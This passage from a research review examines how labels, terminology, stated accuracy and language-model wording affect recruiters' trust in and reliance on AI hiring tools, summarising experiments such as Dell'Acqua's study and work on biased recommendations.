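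The evidence on brands and seals comes mostly from outside hiring. Schlicker and colleagues treat a brand's popularity as only weakly related to how trustworthy a system is. They also cite research in which people misinterpreted ecolabels, fair-trade labels and "trusted shops" labels, and they expect people to misinterpret a "trustworthy AI" label too. People may assume the label covers whatever they care about and look no further. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which applies the model to university chatbots, notes that interface design can also strongly influence how trustworthy people think a system is, even though it has little to do with the system's quality.

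### Telling people that a human was involved

Kares, König and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support*, tested whether people trust a shortlist more if they think a person helped to draw it up. In the first of two experiments, 170 participants imagined that they were a company's HR manager with 103 applicants for a job. They saw a shortlist of 12, with a photo and a short profile of each. Some participants read that an HR employee had made the selection, others that an automated system had, and the rest that the two had worked together. The shortlist contained either equal numbers of men and women or mostly men. Participants accepted or rejected it, then rated their trust in whoever or whatever had produced it from 1 to 5. The second experiment, with 154 participants, used the same procedure for choosing staff to receive a bonus.

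| | HR employee | Automated system | Employee and system together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, hiring | 2.92 | 2.20 | 2.93 |
| Trust, bonuses | 3.35 | 2.80 | 3.45 |
| Rejected the shortlist, hiring | 36% | 39% | 37% |
| Rejected the shortlist, bonuses | 27% | 22% | 30% |

The trust figures are for shortlists with equal numbers of men and women, while the rejection rates also include shortlists of mostly men. A shortlist of mostly men lowered trust by about half a point, and this drop did not clearly differ between the three sources.

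Adding an employee to the automated system raised participants' trust to the level they placed in the employee working alone, but made no detectable difference to whether they accepted the shortlist. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found a similar split between trust and reliance. But the groups in the two experiments had only 49 to 62 members, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect on acceptance. Most of the participants were psychology students. In the hiring experiment, 39% had some experience of personnel selection, about half of them only as applicants.

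The word "cooperation" was enough to increase participants' trust, even though they knew nothing about what the employee had done. An employer could just as truthfully use the word to describe the role of a manager who barely looks at the applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* therefore treats a human in the loop as weak evidence unless the reviewer has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

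### "AI", "algorithm" or "statistical model"

A tool's name also affects what people think of it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms for the same general kind of software and asked what they associated with it. People thought "artificial intelligence" more capable than an "algorithm", a "decision support system" or a "sophisticated statistical model". But when participants compared the software with humans on 13 tasks, the term made no significant difference. They expected software to be somewhat worse than a person at evaluating application documents and much worse at evaluating job interviews.

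In a second study, 622 people read a short story about a decision at work. In one version, software assigned a factory worker to a maintenance job. In the other, which is closer to hiring, it evaluated a customer service employee by analysing recordings of his calls. Averaged over both stories, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". However, the statistical model was the most trusted software for evaluating the employee and the least trusted for assigning the maintenance work. For the evaluation, people trusted a human manager more than software under any name.

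Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, found that people responded more favourably to software after it made a mistake if it had been described as "AI". In their first study, 286 people predicted the grades of 12 students, one at a time, with the help of a forecasting system. Half read that it was a self-learning AI system and half that it was a rule-based algorithmic system, but both groups saw the same forecasts. These were almost perfect for five rounds, wrong by more than 20% in the sixth, and almost perfect again after that. After each round, participants rated their confidence in the system's forecasts from 0 to 100.

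After the mistake, trust averaged 67 among people who thought they were using AI and 57 among those who thought they were using an algorithm. Two further studies used financial forecasts. With stock prices, the gap in trust was 7 points in one study and 4.5 in the other. With cryptocurrencies, which participants had learned were harder to predict, it was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

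Candrian and Scherer attribute the gap to what people thought had caused the mistake. Those who believed they were using a rule-based system were more likely to expect the same mistake again. That inference is reasonable because participants received a description of how the system worked as well as its name. The studies therefore can't show the effect of the word "AI" alone.

The two sets of results are compatible. Langer and colleagues asked for first impressions of software that made decisions about employees, whereas Candrian and Scherer measured trust in a forecasting system that had just failed. Neither tested a selection tool. If the effect carries over to hiring, recruiters would forgive the errors of a fixed scoring formula more than they should if its vendor described it as self-learning AI. The same might happen with a tool that uses AI but doesn't learn from a recruiter's corrections.

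### Giving the tool a face

An avatar could have a similar effect, since a vendor can put a friendly face on any software, however well it works. Schlicker and colleagues cite research linking human-like design to greater trust, but most of it is not about hiring. Talay's *Is Your Co-Worker Human Enough to Trust?*, from a doctoral project at Leeds University Business School, describes an experiment in which participants act as HR professionals and evaluate candidates with an AI assistant. The assistant appears either as a human-like avatar or as a basic chatbot, and its accuracy is either high or low.

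The design tests whether a face can compensate for poor recommendations. Talay plans to record how often participants follow the assistant, how quickly they decide, and how much they say they trust it. Sensors will also measure skin conductance and heart rate for signs of stress. The project outline gives no results.

### How a language model sounds

Nearly all the cues described so far are the same for every applicant, so they can't help a recruiter tell the tool's good recommendations from its bad ones. A written assessment could help, because it differs for each applicant. If a language model's assessments sounded confident when they were right and doubtful when they were wrong, the recruiter would know which files to check.

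Most research on whether models do this comes from outside hiring. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's internal confidence with readers' confidence in its answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words as it generates text, and researchers can use those probabilities to estimate how likely the model is to be right. Participants saw a general-knowledge question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not the probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

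The researchers compared the models' internal probabilities with readers' confidence using AUC, here the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. The internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the model, while the readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. So the models contained a useful signal that their explanations didn't convey. When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the internal probabilities, such as "I am not sure" for a low one, readers got better at telling right answers from wrong.

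These were older models, and the participants mostly couldn't check the answers themselves. A recruiter can compare an assessment with the CV, so the gap may be smaller in hiring if the recruiter does so.

#### Confident words and confident numbers

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three models on nearly 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and had them express how sure they were. When GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, it was wrong about 15% of the time, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Two smaller Llama models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time when they used such wording, and their confident answers were no more accurate than their hesitant ones.

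Models rarely express doubt unless asked, and according to the paper, people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. A summary that plainly states "strong leadership experience" may therefore be more persuasive than one that emphasises it. In one experiment, the same bilingual speakers were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English, so an employer that uses one tool in several countries can't assume that "probably" will make recruiters equally cautious everywhere.

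Asking a model to state its confidence as a number instead of in words may make it overstate its certainty more often. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on cases in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. The study tested a model's rating of its own confidence, not a match score, but a recruiter who sees "confidence: 5 out of 5" next to a match score might well take it as the more scientific of the two signals.

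Experienced users might still learn what a particular tool's hedges mean, but only if the model used them consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found no stable relationship between models' hedging words and their internal confidence. Different people also take the same sentence to imply different probabilities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) proposes software that rewrites a model's answers so that the wording fits the evidence better. It reports some improvement but describes the general problem as "largely unsolved".

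In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), researchers gave nine language models completed hiring questionnaires and asked each model to act as an HR manager. None of the models rejected anyone. GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat gave every candidate the verdict "Strongly Recommend", which sounds decisive but doesn't help distinguish between candidates. A recruiter who saw only one of those assessments couldn't have known that every other candidate got the same verdict.

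#### Longer reasons and references

Longer explanations can also make people more confident in a tool's answers. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations from a bare statement of about nine words to a paragraph of 64 to 115. Readers thought an answer was more likely to be correct when its explanation was longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

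Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied the effect of showing people an AI's reasoning in a hiring task. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers and predicted whether each of 40 candidates should be hired, earning a small payment for every correct decision. A formula that combined ratings for education, experience and personality fit determined the right answer. Participants first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw one line of reasoning, and others saw three lines of reasoning that led to the same conclusion.

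For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI had the personality rating. For the other 20, participants could see it and knew that the AI did not have it. This gave them good reason to overrule the AI more often, and they did, but less so when they saw its reasoning. Participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who saw the brief version and 81.7% for the long one.

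The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when the AI gave no reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. Part of that difference may arise because participants who saw reasons started with slightly higher accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was usually wise. The effects are also small, and online participants working from three ratings may not behave like recruiters reading CVs. Still, the AI's reasons made participants more likely to go along with it, even though they knew exactly what it was missing and had already made up their own minds.

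Unlike Steyvers and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found no difference in agreement between short and long reasons. Their short reasons were already complete arguments, so perhaps having any plausible reason matters more than its length.

References, like reasons, can make people trust a tool more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. They reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random from other people's queries. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, either because of what they found or because they were already suspicious. A candidate summary that refers to particular lines of a CV could also seem more credible, whether or not those lines support the score.

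## Does telling recruiters a tool's accuracy improve their decisions?

A tool's stated accuracy should be among the more useful trust cues, because it describes the tool's results rather than its appearance. But like most such cues, it is the same for every applicant, so it can only help recruiters decide whether to use the tool and how much to check it.

The best-known experiment on this question suggests that telling recruiters a tool is highly accurate may make their decisions worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) argues that recruiters with a very good tool stop paying attention and so make worse decisions than recruiters with a poorer one. The paper has stronger evidence for the inattention than for the worse decisions.

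### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, clicking buttons to reveal parts of each CV. For each one, they decided whether to invite the applicant to an interview and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. Accurate recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20.

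Recruiters were told to consider only mathematical ability, which allowed Dell'Acqua to mark their answers. The applications described real people who had taken a numeracy test in the OECD's international survey of adult skills. A decision counted as right if the recruiter invited someone who scored above a set threshold or turned down someone who scored below it.

Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter one of three tools or no tool. The first tool reported the right answer. The other two came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers had written algorithms to predict numeracy. The better tool was the best of those algorithms, and the weaker one combined two middling algorithms. The instructions told recruiters how often their own tool had been right in earlier tests, which was more than 99% of the time for the first tool, about 85% for the better algorithm and about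 75% for the weaker one.

Recruiters judged the first four applications without a tool and the next eight with one, and learned after each of these whether they had been right. The main results cover the other 32 applications, which came without feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Over 99% tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
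| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters followed a tool more often when its stated accuracy was higher. Even so, those with the nearly perfect tool overrode about 15% of its recommendations, and almost all of these overrides were mistakes. The figures for the three tools are adjusted for differences between the recruiters, such as education and hourly rate.

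Recruiters with the 75% tool did slightly better than those with the 85% tool. Their share of correct decisions was 3.1 percentage points higher than that of recruiters with no tool, compared with 2.1 points higher for the 85% tool. The one-point difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.52). The data are compatible with anything from an advantage of about two points for the 85% tool to an advantage of about four points for the 75% tool.

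The case for a real difference depends on the confidence-weighted score, which ranges from 1 for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence to 10 for a right decision made with extreme confidence. Recruiters with the weaker tool scored 0.21 points higher (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). Dell’Acqua had registered both measures in advance, so the score was not picked afterwards for its favourable result. But a marginal result on one of two measures is weak evidence that a worse tool leads to better hiring.

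The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those with no tool, and about 11 seconds longer than those with the 85% tool (p < 0.01). They didn't click on significantly more parts of the CV, so they may have spent the extra time thinking harder about the same information.

The paper also concludes that recruiters with the weaker tool learned to use it better, and that experienced recruiters accounted for most of its benefit. The figures give little support to either claim. The weaker tool's advantage over no tool fell slightly, from 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications to 3.1 in the second. The advantage was 3.1 points for recruiters who said they had considerable experience and 0.4 for the others, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differed.

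### Why a better tool might lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua's explanation is a mathematical model of a recruiter who decides whether checking an application is worth the effort. Each candidate is either suitable or unsuitable, and *p* is the share who are suitable. The tool gives each candidate a signal *s* between 0 and 1, with higher values for candidates who look more suitable.

The tool's precision is a number *a*, which is at least 1. Among suitable candidates, the signal has the probability density *a*·sᵃ⁻¹, and among unsuitable ones it has the density *a*·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹. When *a* is 1, both groups get the same even spread of signals, so the tool is worthless. As *a* rises, suitable candidates bunch towards 1 and unsuitable ones towards 0. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with signal *s* is suitable:

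probability suitable = sᵃ⁻¹p / [sᵃ⁻¹p + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)]

The recruiter can act on this probability straight away or check the application, which takes time and effort *C*. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. In the model, checking always reveals the truth, so it is worth 1 − *C*. A recruiter who wants the best result for the least effort therefore checks whenever the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise accepts what the tool suggests.

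Suppose half of the candidates are suitable (*p* = 0.5), checking costs 0.2, and a candidate has a signal of 0.7. If the tool's precision is 2, the candidate has a 0.70 probability of being suitable. This is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the recruiter checks and gets the right answer. If the precision is 3, the probability rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. The recruiter then accepts the candidate without checking and is wrong about 15% of the time, so the decision is less accurate even though the tool is more precise.

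The recruiter's choice in this example is reasonable, because accepting the candidate is worth 0.845 and checking is worth only 0.80. However, the recruiter has to do the work of checking, while the employer suffers the consequences of a bad decision. An employer who pays for the recruiter's time might also prefer the quicker decision.

A single signal also gives a one-sided picture, because a better tool makes fewer mistakes among the candidates nobody checks. With the same values of *p* and *C*, Dell’Acqua's equations give these results across all candidates:

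| Precision (*a*) | Accuracy of the tool alone | Candidates checked | Accuracy of recruiter and tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 2.74 | 85% | 32% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

Joint accuracy falls and then rises as the tool improves, the U-shape that Dell'Acqua proves is possible. But joint accuracy is almost the same with the 75% and 85% tools, and the recruiter with the better tool does about half as much checking. Which tool gives higher joint accuracy depends on the cost of a check, *C*. If *C* is 0.1, joint accuracy is 99.0% with the 75% tool and 98.4% with the 85% tool. If *C* is 0.3, it is 91.0% with the 75% tool and 92.9% with the 85% tool. The model therefore shows that a better tool can lead to worse decisions, but not that it usually will.

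#### When checking doesn't reveal the truth

Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity that a check always reveals the truth. This makes a worthless tool as good as a perfect one, because a recruiter with a worthless tool checks everybody and never makes a mistake. But the real recruiters who worked without a tool were right only 72.3% of the time. Dell'Acqua argues that with imperfect checks the curve would look more like a J. Accuracy could still dip as the tool improved, but a perfect tool would beat a worthless one.

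Imperfect checks can also reverse the advice that follows from the model. For the candidate with a signal of 0.7 and a tool with a precision of 3, accepting the tool's suggestion is right 84.5% of the time. Recruiters who instead check the CV and ignore the tool's signal put in more effort and make worse decisions if their own judgement is right 72% of the time.

In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters act on the precision they believe the tool has, so what employers tell them about it matters. Dell'Acqua proves that, when the tool is no more accurate than the person, underestimating it never makes recruiters' decisions less accurate, because their doubts only lead them to check more. Both imperfect tools in the experiment were more accurate than the recruiters who worked alone, so the proof does not justify understating the accuracy of such tools to keep staff alert.

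### Would the tool have done better alone?

Jason Collins's blog post *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) objects to the idea that these recruiters paid too little attention. Recruiters who used the 85% tool were right 74.4% of the time, so their interventions made decisions more than ten percentage points less accurate than the tool alone would have been. Those with the 75% tool were almost exactly as accurate as the tool alone. Collins concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to keep them attentive.

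The published averages also give a rough idea of what the recruiters got wrong. For recruiters with the 85% tool to follow 74% of its recommendations and be right 74.4% of the time, the results per 100 applications must have been roughly as follows:

| | Recruiters followed | Recruiters overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool was right** | 67 | 18 | 85 |
| **Tool was wrong** | 7 | 8 | 15 |

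The recruiters accepted about half of the tool's mistakes, which fits the idea that they had stopped paying close attention. But they accepted only 7 wrong recommendations, while they rejected 18 correct ones. Under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance, so a warning that made these recruiters more suspicious of all the tool's advice would probably have lowered their accuracy.

By the same calculation, recruiters using the 75% tool would have had to catch nearly all of its 25 mistakes per 100 applications while rejecting almost as many correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who made mistakes on more than a quarter of applications without a tool. If a recruiter who was right 72% of the time never saw the tool's advice, and their mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, they would still agree with it about 61% of the time. The reported 53% may therefore measure something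 other than simple agreement, so it is safer not to rely on it heavily.

Collins's point agrees with research on other tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. People and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but usually beat both when the people were better. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no such overall disadvantage.

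Dell'Acqua's recommendation is harder to apply to ordinary hiring. He knew every applicant's numeracy score and excluded all other considerations, whereas an employer may want someone who can also explain the software to customers. And if a tool is called "85% accurate" only because it matches past hiring decisions 85% of the time, that figure doesn't justify removing the recruiter.

Some accounts of the experiment overstate its results. In Dell'Acqua's figures, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, but Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, states that they made worse ones. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, written for managers, makes the more defensible claim that the combined performance of people and AI may not improve as much as the AI does.

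### What the recruiters were responding to

The experiment couldn't show that stating the accuracy improved recruiters' decisions, even if those using the weaker tool did decide better, because the recruiters who read "about 75%" also received worse recommendations. Recruiters will disagree with a weaker tool about a CV more often, and settling a disagreement takes time. The extra 10 seconds could have come from the statement, the disagreements or both.

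Recruiters also saw how their tool did on eight applications in a practice round, but this probably taught them little about which tool they had. On average, the 75% accurate tool would get six of the eight right and the 85% accurate tool 6.8, a difference few people would notice.

Collins points out that the descriptions of the two tools differed in wording as well as percentage. According to the instructions, the better tool had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had been performing "well" and had made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect but that the wording may have. He also expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication, but is more optimistic that the difference in time would remain. These are guesses, but a new experiment could test them by giving recruiters the same tool with different descriptions.

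Dell'Acqua also compares the groups with the 75% and 85% tools to estimate how following the tool affected accuracy. The estimate is negative, but far from significant for right-or-wrong decisions and only marginally significant on the confidence-weighted scale. In this estimate, the whole difference in accuracy is attributed to how often recruiters followed the tool, even though the two groups were also following different advice.

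### Changing the stated accuracy and nothing else

To isolate the effect of stating a tool's accuracy, researchers have to give people equally good advice and vary only what they say about it. Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues (2026) did this with 83 doctors training to be general practitioners in *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*. The doctors judged whether skin lesions in 50 photographs were malignant or benign, then saw a suggestion and could change their answers. They read that the suggestions came from a more accurate AI tool for one block of photographs and a less accurate one for the other. The suggestions were actually equally accurate in both blocks.

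Whether the tool was described as highly accurate or less accurate made no detectable difference to how much the doctors relied on its suggestions (p = 0.319) or how many lesions they classified correctly (p = 0.923). Their confidence rose from 6.81 to 7.05 out of 10 when they thought the tool was highly accurate, but didn't rise significantly when they thought it was less accurate.

The suggestions themselves did help. The doctors' odds of switching to a suggestion were about twice as high when it was right as when it was wrong, and they ended up slightly more accurate than either they or the tool had been alone. The stated accuracy was the same for every lesion in a block, so they told right suggestions from wrong ones by looking at the photographs. This study is more relevant to hiring than most of the others because the doctors, like recruiters, were trained people judging cases in their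 own field. But with 83 participants, it could have missed a small effect.

Much larger experiments with lay people have found that a tool's stated accuracy does matter. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could then revise their own. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in an earlier test, and others read nothing about its accuracy. All saw the same model predictions.

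People adopted the model's prediction more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60%, 70% or not given. It made little difference whether the figure was 90% or 95%, or whether it was 60%, 70% or absent. Dell’Acqua's 75% and 85% fall between 70% and 90%, so the results don't show whether recruiters would treat those two numbers differently. Stated accuracy explained only about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, and a bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction had no detectable effect.

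A low accuracy figure can also increase people's trust when it shouldn't. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trying to detect deception trusted a model more when told it was about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, than when told nothing about its accuracy. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), people who learned an automated target recognition system's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who didn't, whether the rate was high or low. Yin and colleagues found no such increase with figures of 60% or 70%, so the effect isn't universal. Still, employers have reason to be careful with numbers that sound scientific but describe a poor tool.

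Helping people understand a tool's stated accuracy may not be enough to improve their decisions. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, explained a system's stated accuracy with familiar analogies. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but didn't necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or perform better with it.

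People may also give too little weight to a tool's advice even after learning how accurate it is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers, even though they learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If the AI did about as well on these questions, participants would have improved far more by accepting all its answers. Everyone saw the same accuracy figure, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

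### When an accuracy figure prevents harm

The best evidence that disclosure can improve decisions comes from an experiment with a very inaccurate tool. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave people transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed which contestant was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Only some participants knew their AI's accuracy.

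When participants didn't know that their AI was right only 20% of the time, they relied on it enough to become less accurate than they had been alone. Those who knew the figure relied on it less and avoided that drop in accuracy. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, people improved by about as much whether or not they knew its accuracy. An AI that was right 40% of the time didn't improve their results, even when they knew how accurate it was.

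Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this pattern to prior expectations. Participants generally expected the AI to spot lies better than the two weaker versions did, so the true figures corrected them. The best version performed about as well as they had expected, so its figure gave them no reason to change their behaviour. On this account, stating a tool's accuracy helps when the figure is surprising, especially when it shows that the tool is less accurate than its user.

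Accuracy information is most useful to recruiters who assume that any commercial tool must be fairly good when the tool in question isn't. Its vendor then has the most to lose by disclosing its accuracy, which makes it harder to rely on vendors to volunteer the information. Vendors of good tools can advertise their accuracy, but the figure may do little to improve recruiters' decisions.

Research is still under way on whether the form of the accuracy statement matters. Nguyen (2026) has registered an experiment, *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, in which 300 people will estimate the calories in photographed meals after receiving the same AI advice. Some will read that the system was accurate in 80 of 100 cases, some that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100, and some will read nothing about its accuracy. Nguyen will measure how far each person's estimate moves towards the AI's.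 The experiment runs until the end of December 2026 and has no results yet.

### When people can see how well a tool works

People who can see how often a tool is right don't have to rely on its stated accuracy. Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, Yin and colleagues showed participants their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80% for every participant. After that, stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction.

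In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right in either 55% or 100% of the cases in the first half. People who had seen it score 55% no longer followed it significantly more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%, but those who had seen it score 100% still did. In a third experiment, with stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, both the stated and the observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model. Seeing how a model performs can therefore reduce the effect of a misleading accuracy claim, but may not remove it.

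People can also adjust to a tool's performance without changing how much they say they trust it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), participants depended more on an automated adviser as it became more reliable and less on one that became less reliable, but their reported trust didn't change. Participants in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) received immediate feedback on their performance. Their performance rose and fell with the automation's reliability, but their trust did not. As in the French hiring experiment described earlier, reported trust was a poor guide to how people used the tool.

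Participants in these experiments learned the right answers within minutes. Recruiters seldom find out whether their decisions were right, especially about the people they reject, so an inflated accuracy claim could influence them for longer.

Participants in the study by Yin and colleagues seemed to use the feedback to compare the model's observed accuracy with their own, and to follow the model more if it had done better than they had, except when it had fallen well short of its stated accuracy. Recruiters need to make the same comparison to use an accuracy figure sensibly. Following a tool that is right 75% of the time is useful for someone who is right 60% of the time but risky for someone who is right 90% of the time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew their tool's overall accuracy, but had only a dozen practice cases from which to guess their own.

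## When do recruiters follow wrong or biased recommendations?

Recruiters can't tell from a tool's accuracy which of its recommendations are wrong. The mistakes may also follow a pattern, such as lower scores for applicants from one ethnic group. A recommendation is wrong if it misjudges an applicant, whereas a tool is biased if it systematically favours one group for reasons unrelated to the job. A tool can therefore be biased even when none of its recommendations is wrong. If two applicants are equally good and only one interview slot is left, either choice is defensible. But a tool that gives the slot to the White applicant every time is biased, and a recruiter who always accepts its advice discriminates without ever choosing a weaker candidate.

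### Biased advice about equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the US, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each time, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Other people had previously rated these four candidates' work histories as similarly good. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check. All the candidates were men, and the CVs signalled race through names and membership of student and heritage organisations.

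Half of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and half were low paid, such as housekeeper and usher. Participants first chose without AI. They then made three more decisions with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral in one, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. The neutral version recommended one White and one non-White candidate. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate version either reproduced or reversed the racial preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking these CVs.

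Only four candidates were qualified, and participants had to pick three, so they had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of decisions in which two of the three chosen candidates were White.

| Simulated recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
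| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

The differences between participants' choices with no advice and with neutral advice could be due to chance. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices closely tracked its recommendations. For example, in well-paid jobs the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

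The study's design ensured that at least one of the two non-White candidates always got an interview, so the 90% figure does not mean that participants almost shut them out. Without AI, White and non-White candidates each had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI recommended only White candidates for a well-paid job, the chance was about 95% for a White candidate and 55% for a non-White candidate. The ratio between those two chances, 0.58, is still far below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use.

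Participants had little reason to disagree with the AI, since a recommendation is a reasonable tie-breaker when nothing separates the candidates. The experiment therefore shows that people who choose even-handedly on their own can reproduce a tool's bias, but not that they would pick a clearly weaker candidate to follow the tool. Each participant also saw severe bias in only one decision, so they had no chance to spot a pattern across many decisions, as a recruiter who used the same tool every day might.

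Not all of the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study were recruiters. When asked how much experience they had of hiring or managing staff, they most often answered "a small amount", although experience made no detectable difference to the results. The researchers also dropped 345 of the original 2,300 decisions because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, so the results describe the more attentive decisions.

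### What people think of the advice and what they do with it

The French hiring experiment described at the start avoids two of these difficulties, because its participants took part in hiring at work and one of the two CVs was clearly the better match. Participants trusted the human adviser more, but the algorithm's wrong advice led more of them to rank the unsuitable candidate first than the human's did.

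Participants also scored each CV out of 10, and these scores show how the advice shifted their opinions. The table is calculated from the averages that Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux report.

| Advice | Suitable CV's lead over the unsuitable one |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 points |
| Human, right | 0.76 points |
| Human, wrong | 0.32 points |
| Algorithm, right | 0.63 points |
| Algorithm, wrong | −0.20 points |

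Only wrong advice from the algorithm changed the suitable CV's lead by more than chance could explain. After receiving it, these recruiters scored the unsuitable CV higher on average. Right advice from the algorithm made no detectable difference to the lead.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux then looked for traits that predicted who would follow the algorithm's wrong advice. Reported trust in the recommendation was not a significant predictor. Recruiters with more expertise were, if anything, more likely to follow the wrong advice (p = 0.053), and so were those who rated their own judgement above the algorithm's. More conscientious people were less likely to follow it. This was an exploratory analysis with ten possible predictors, so some of these links may be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that experience protects recruiters. One possible reason is that their experience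 was in ordinary recruitment, as only 5% regularly used algorithmic tools and 63% had never used one.

Wilson and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. After the task, participants rated the quality of the AI's recommendations. Even those who rated it as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for a well-paid job when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when they had no AI.

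Among people who said the recommendations weren't important, choices changed by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, with White candidates recommended for well-paid jobs and non-White candidates for low-paid ones. Their choices changed by 49.3% when the bias was reversed. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped version was easier to recognise as bias. These results are exploratory too, and participants gave one overall rating after seeing both neutral and biased recommendations, so it is unclear which ones they had in mind. Still, employers shouldn't assume that recruiters who are sceptical of a tool will resist its advice.

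### Noticing bias and correcting it

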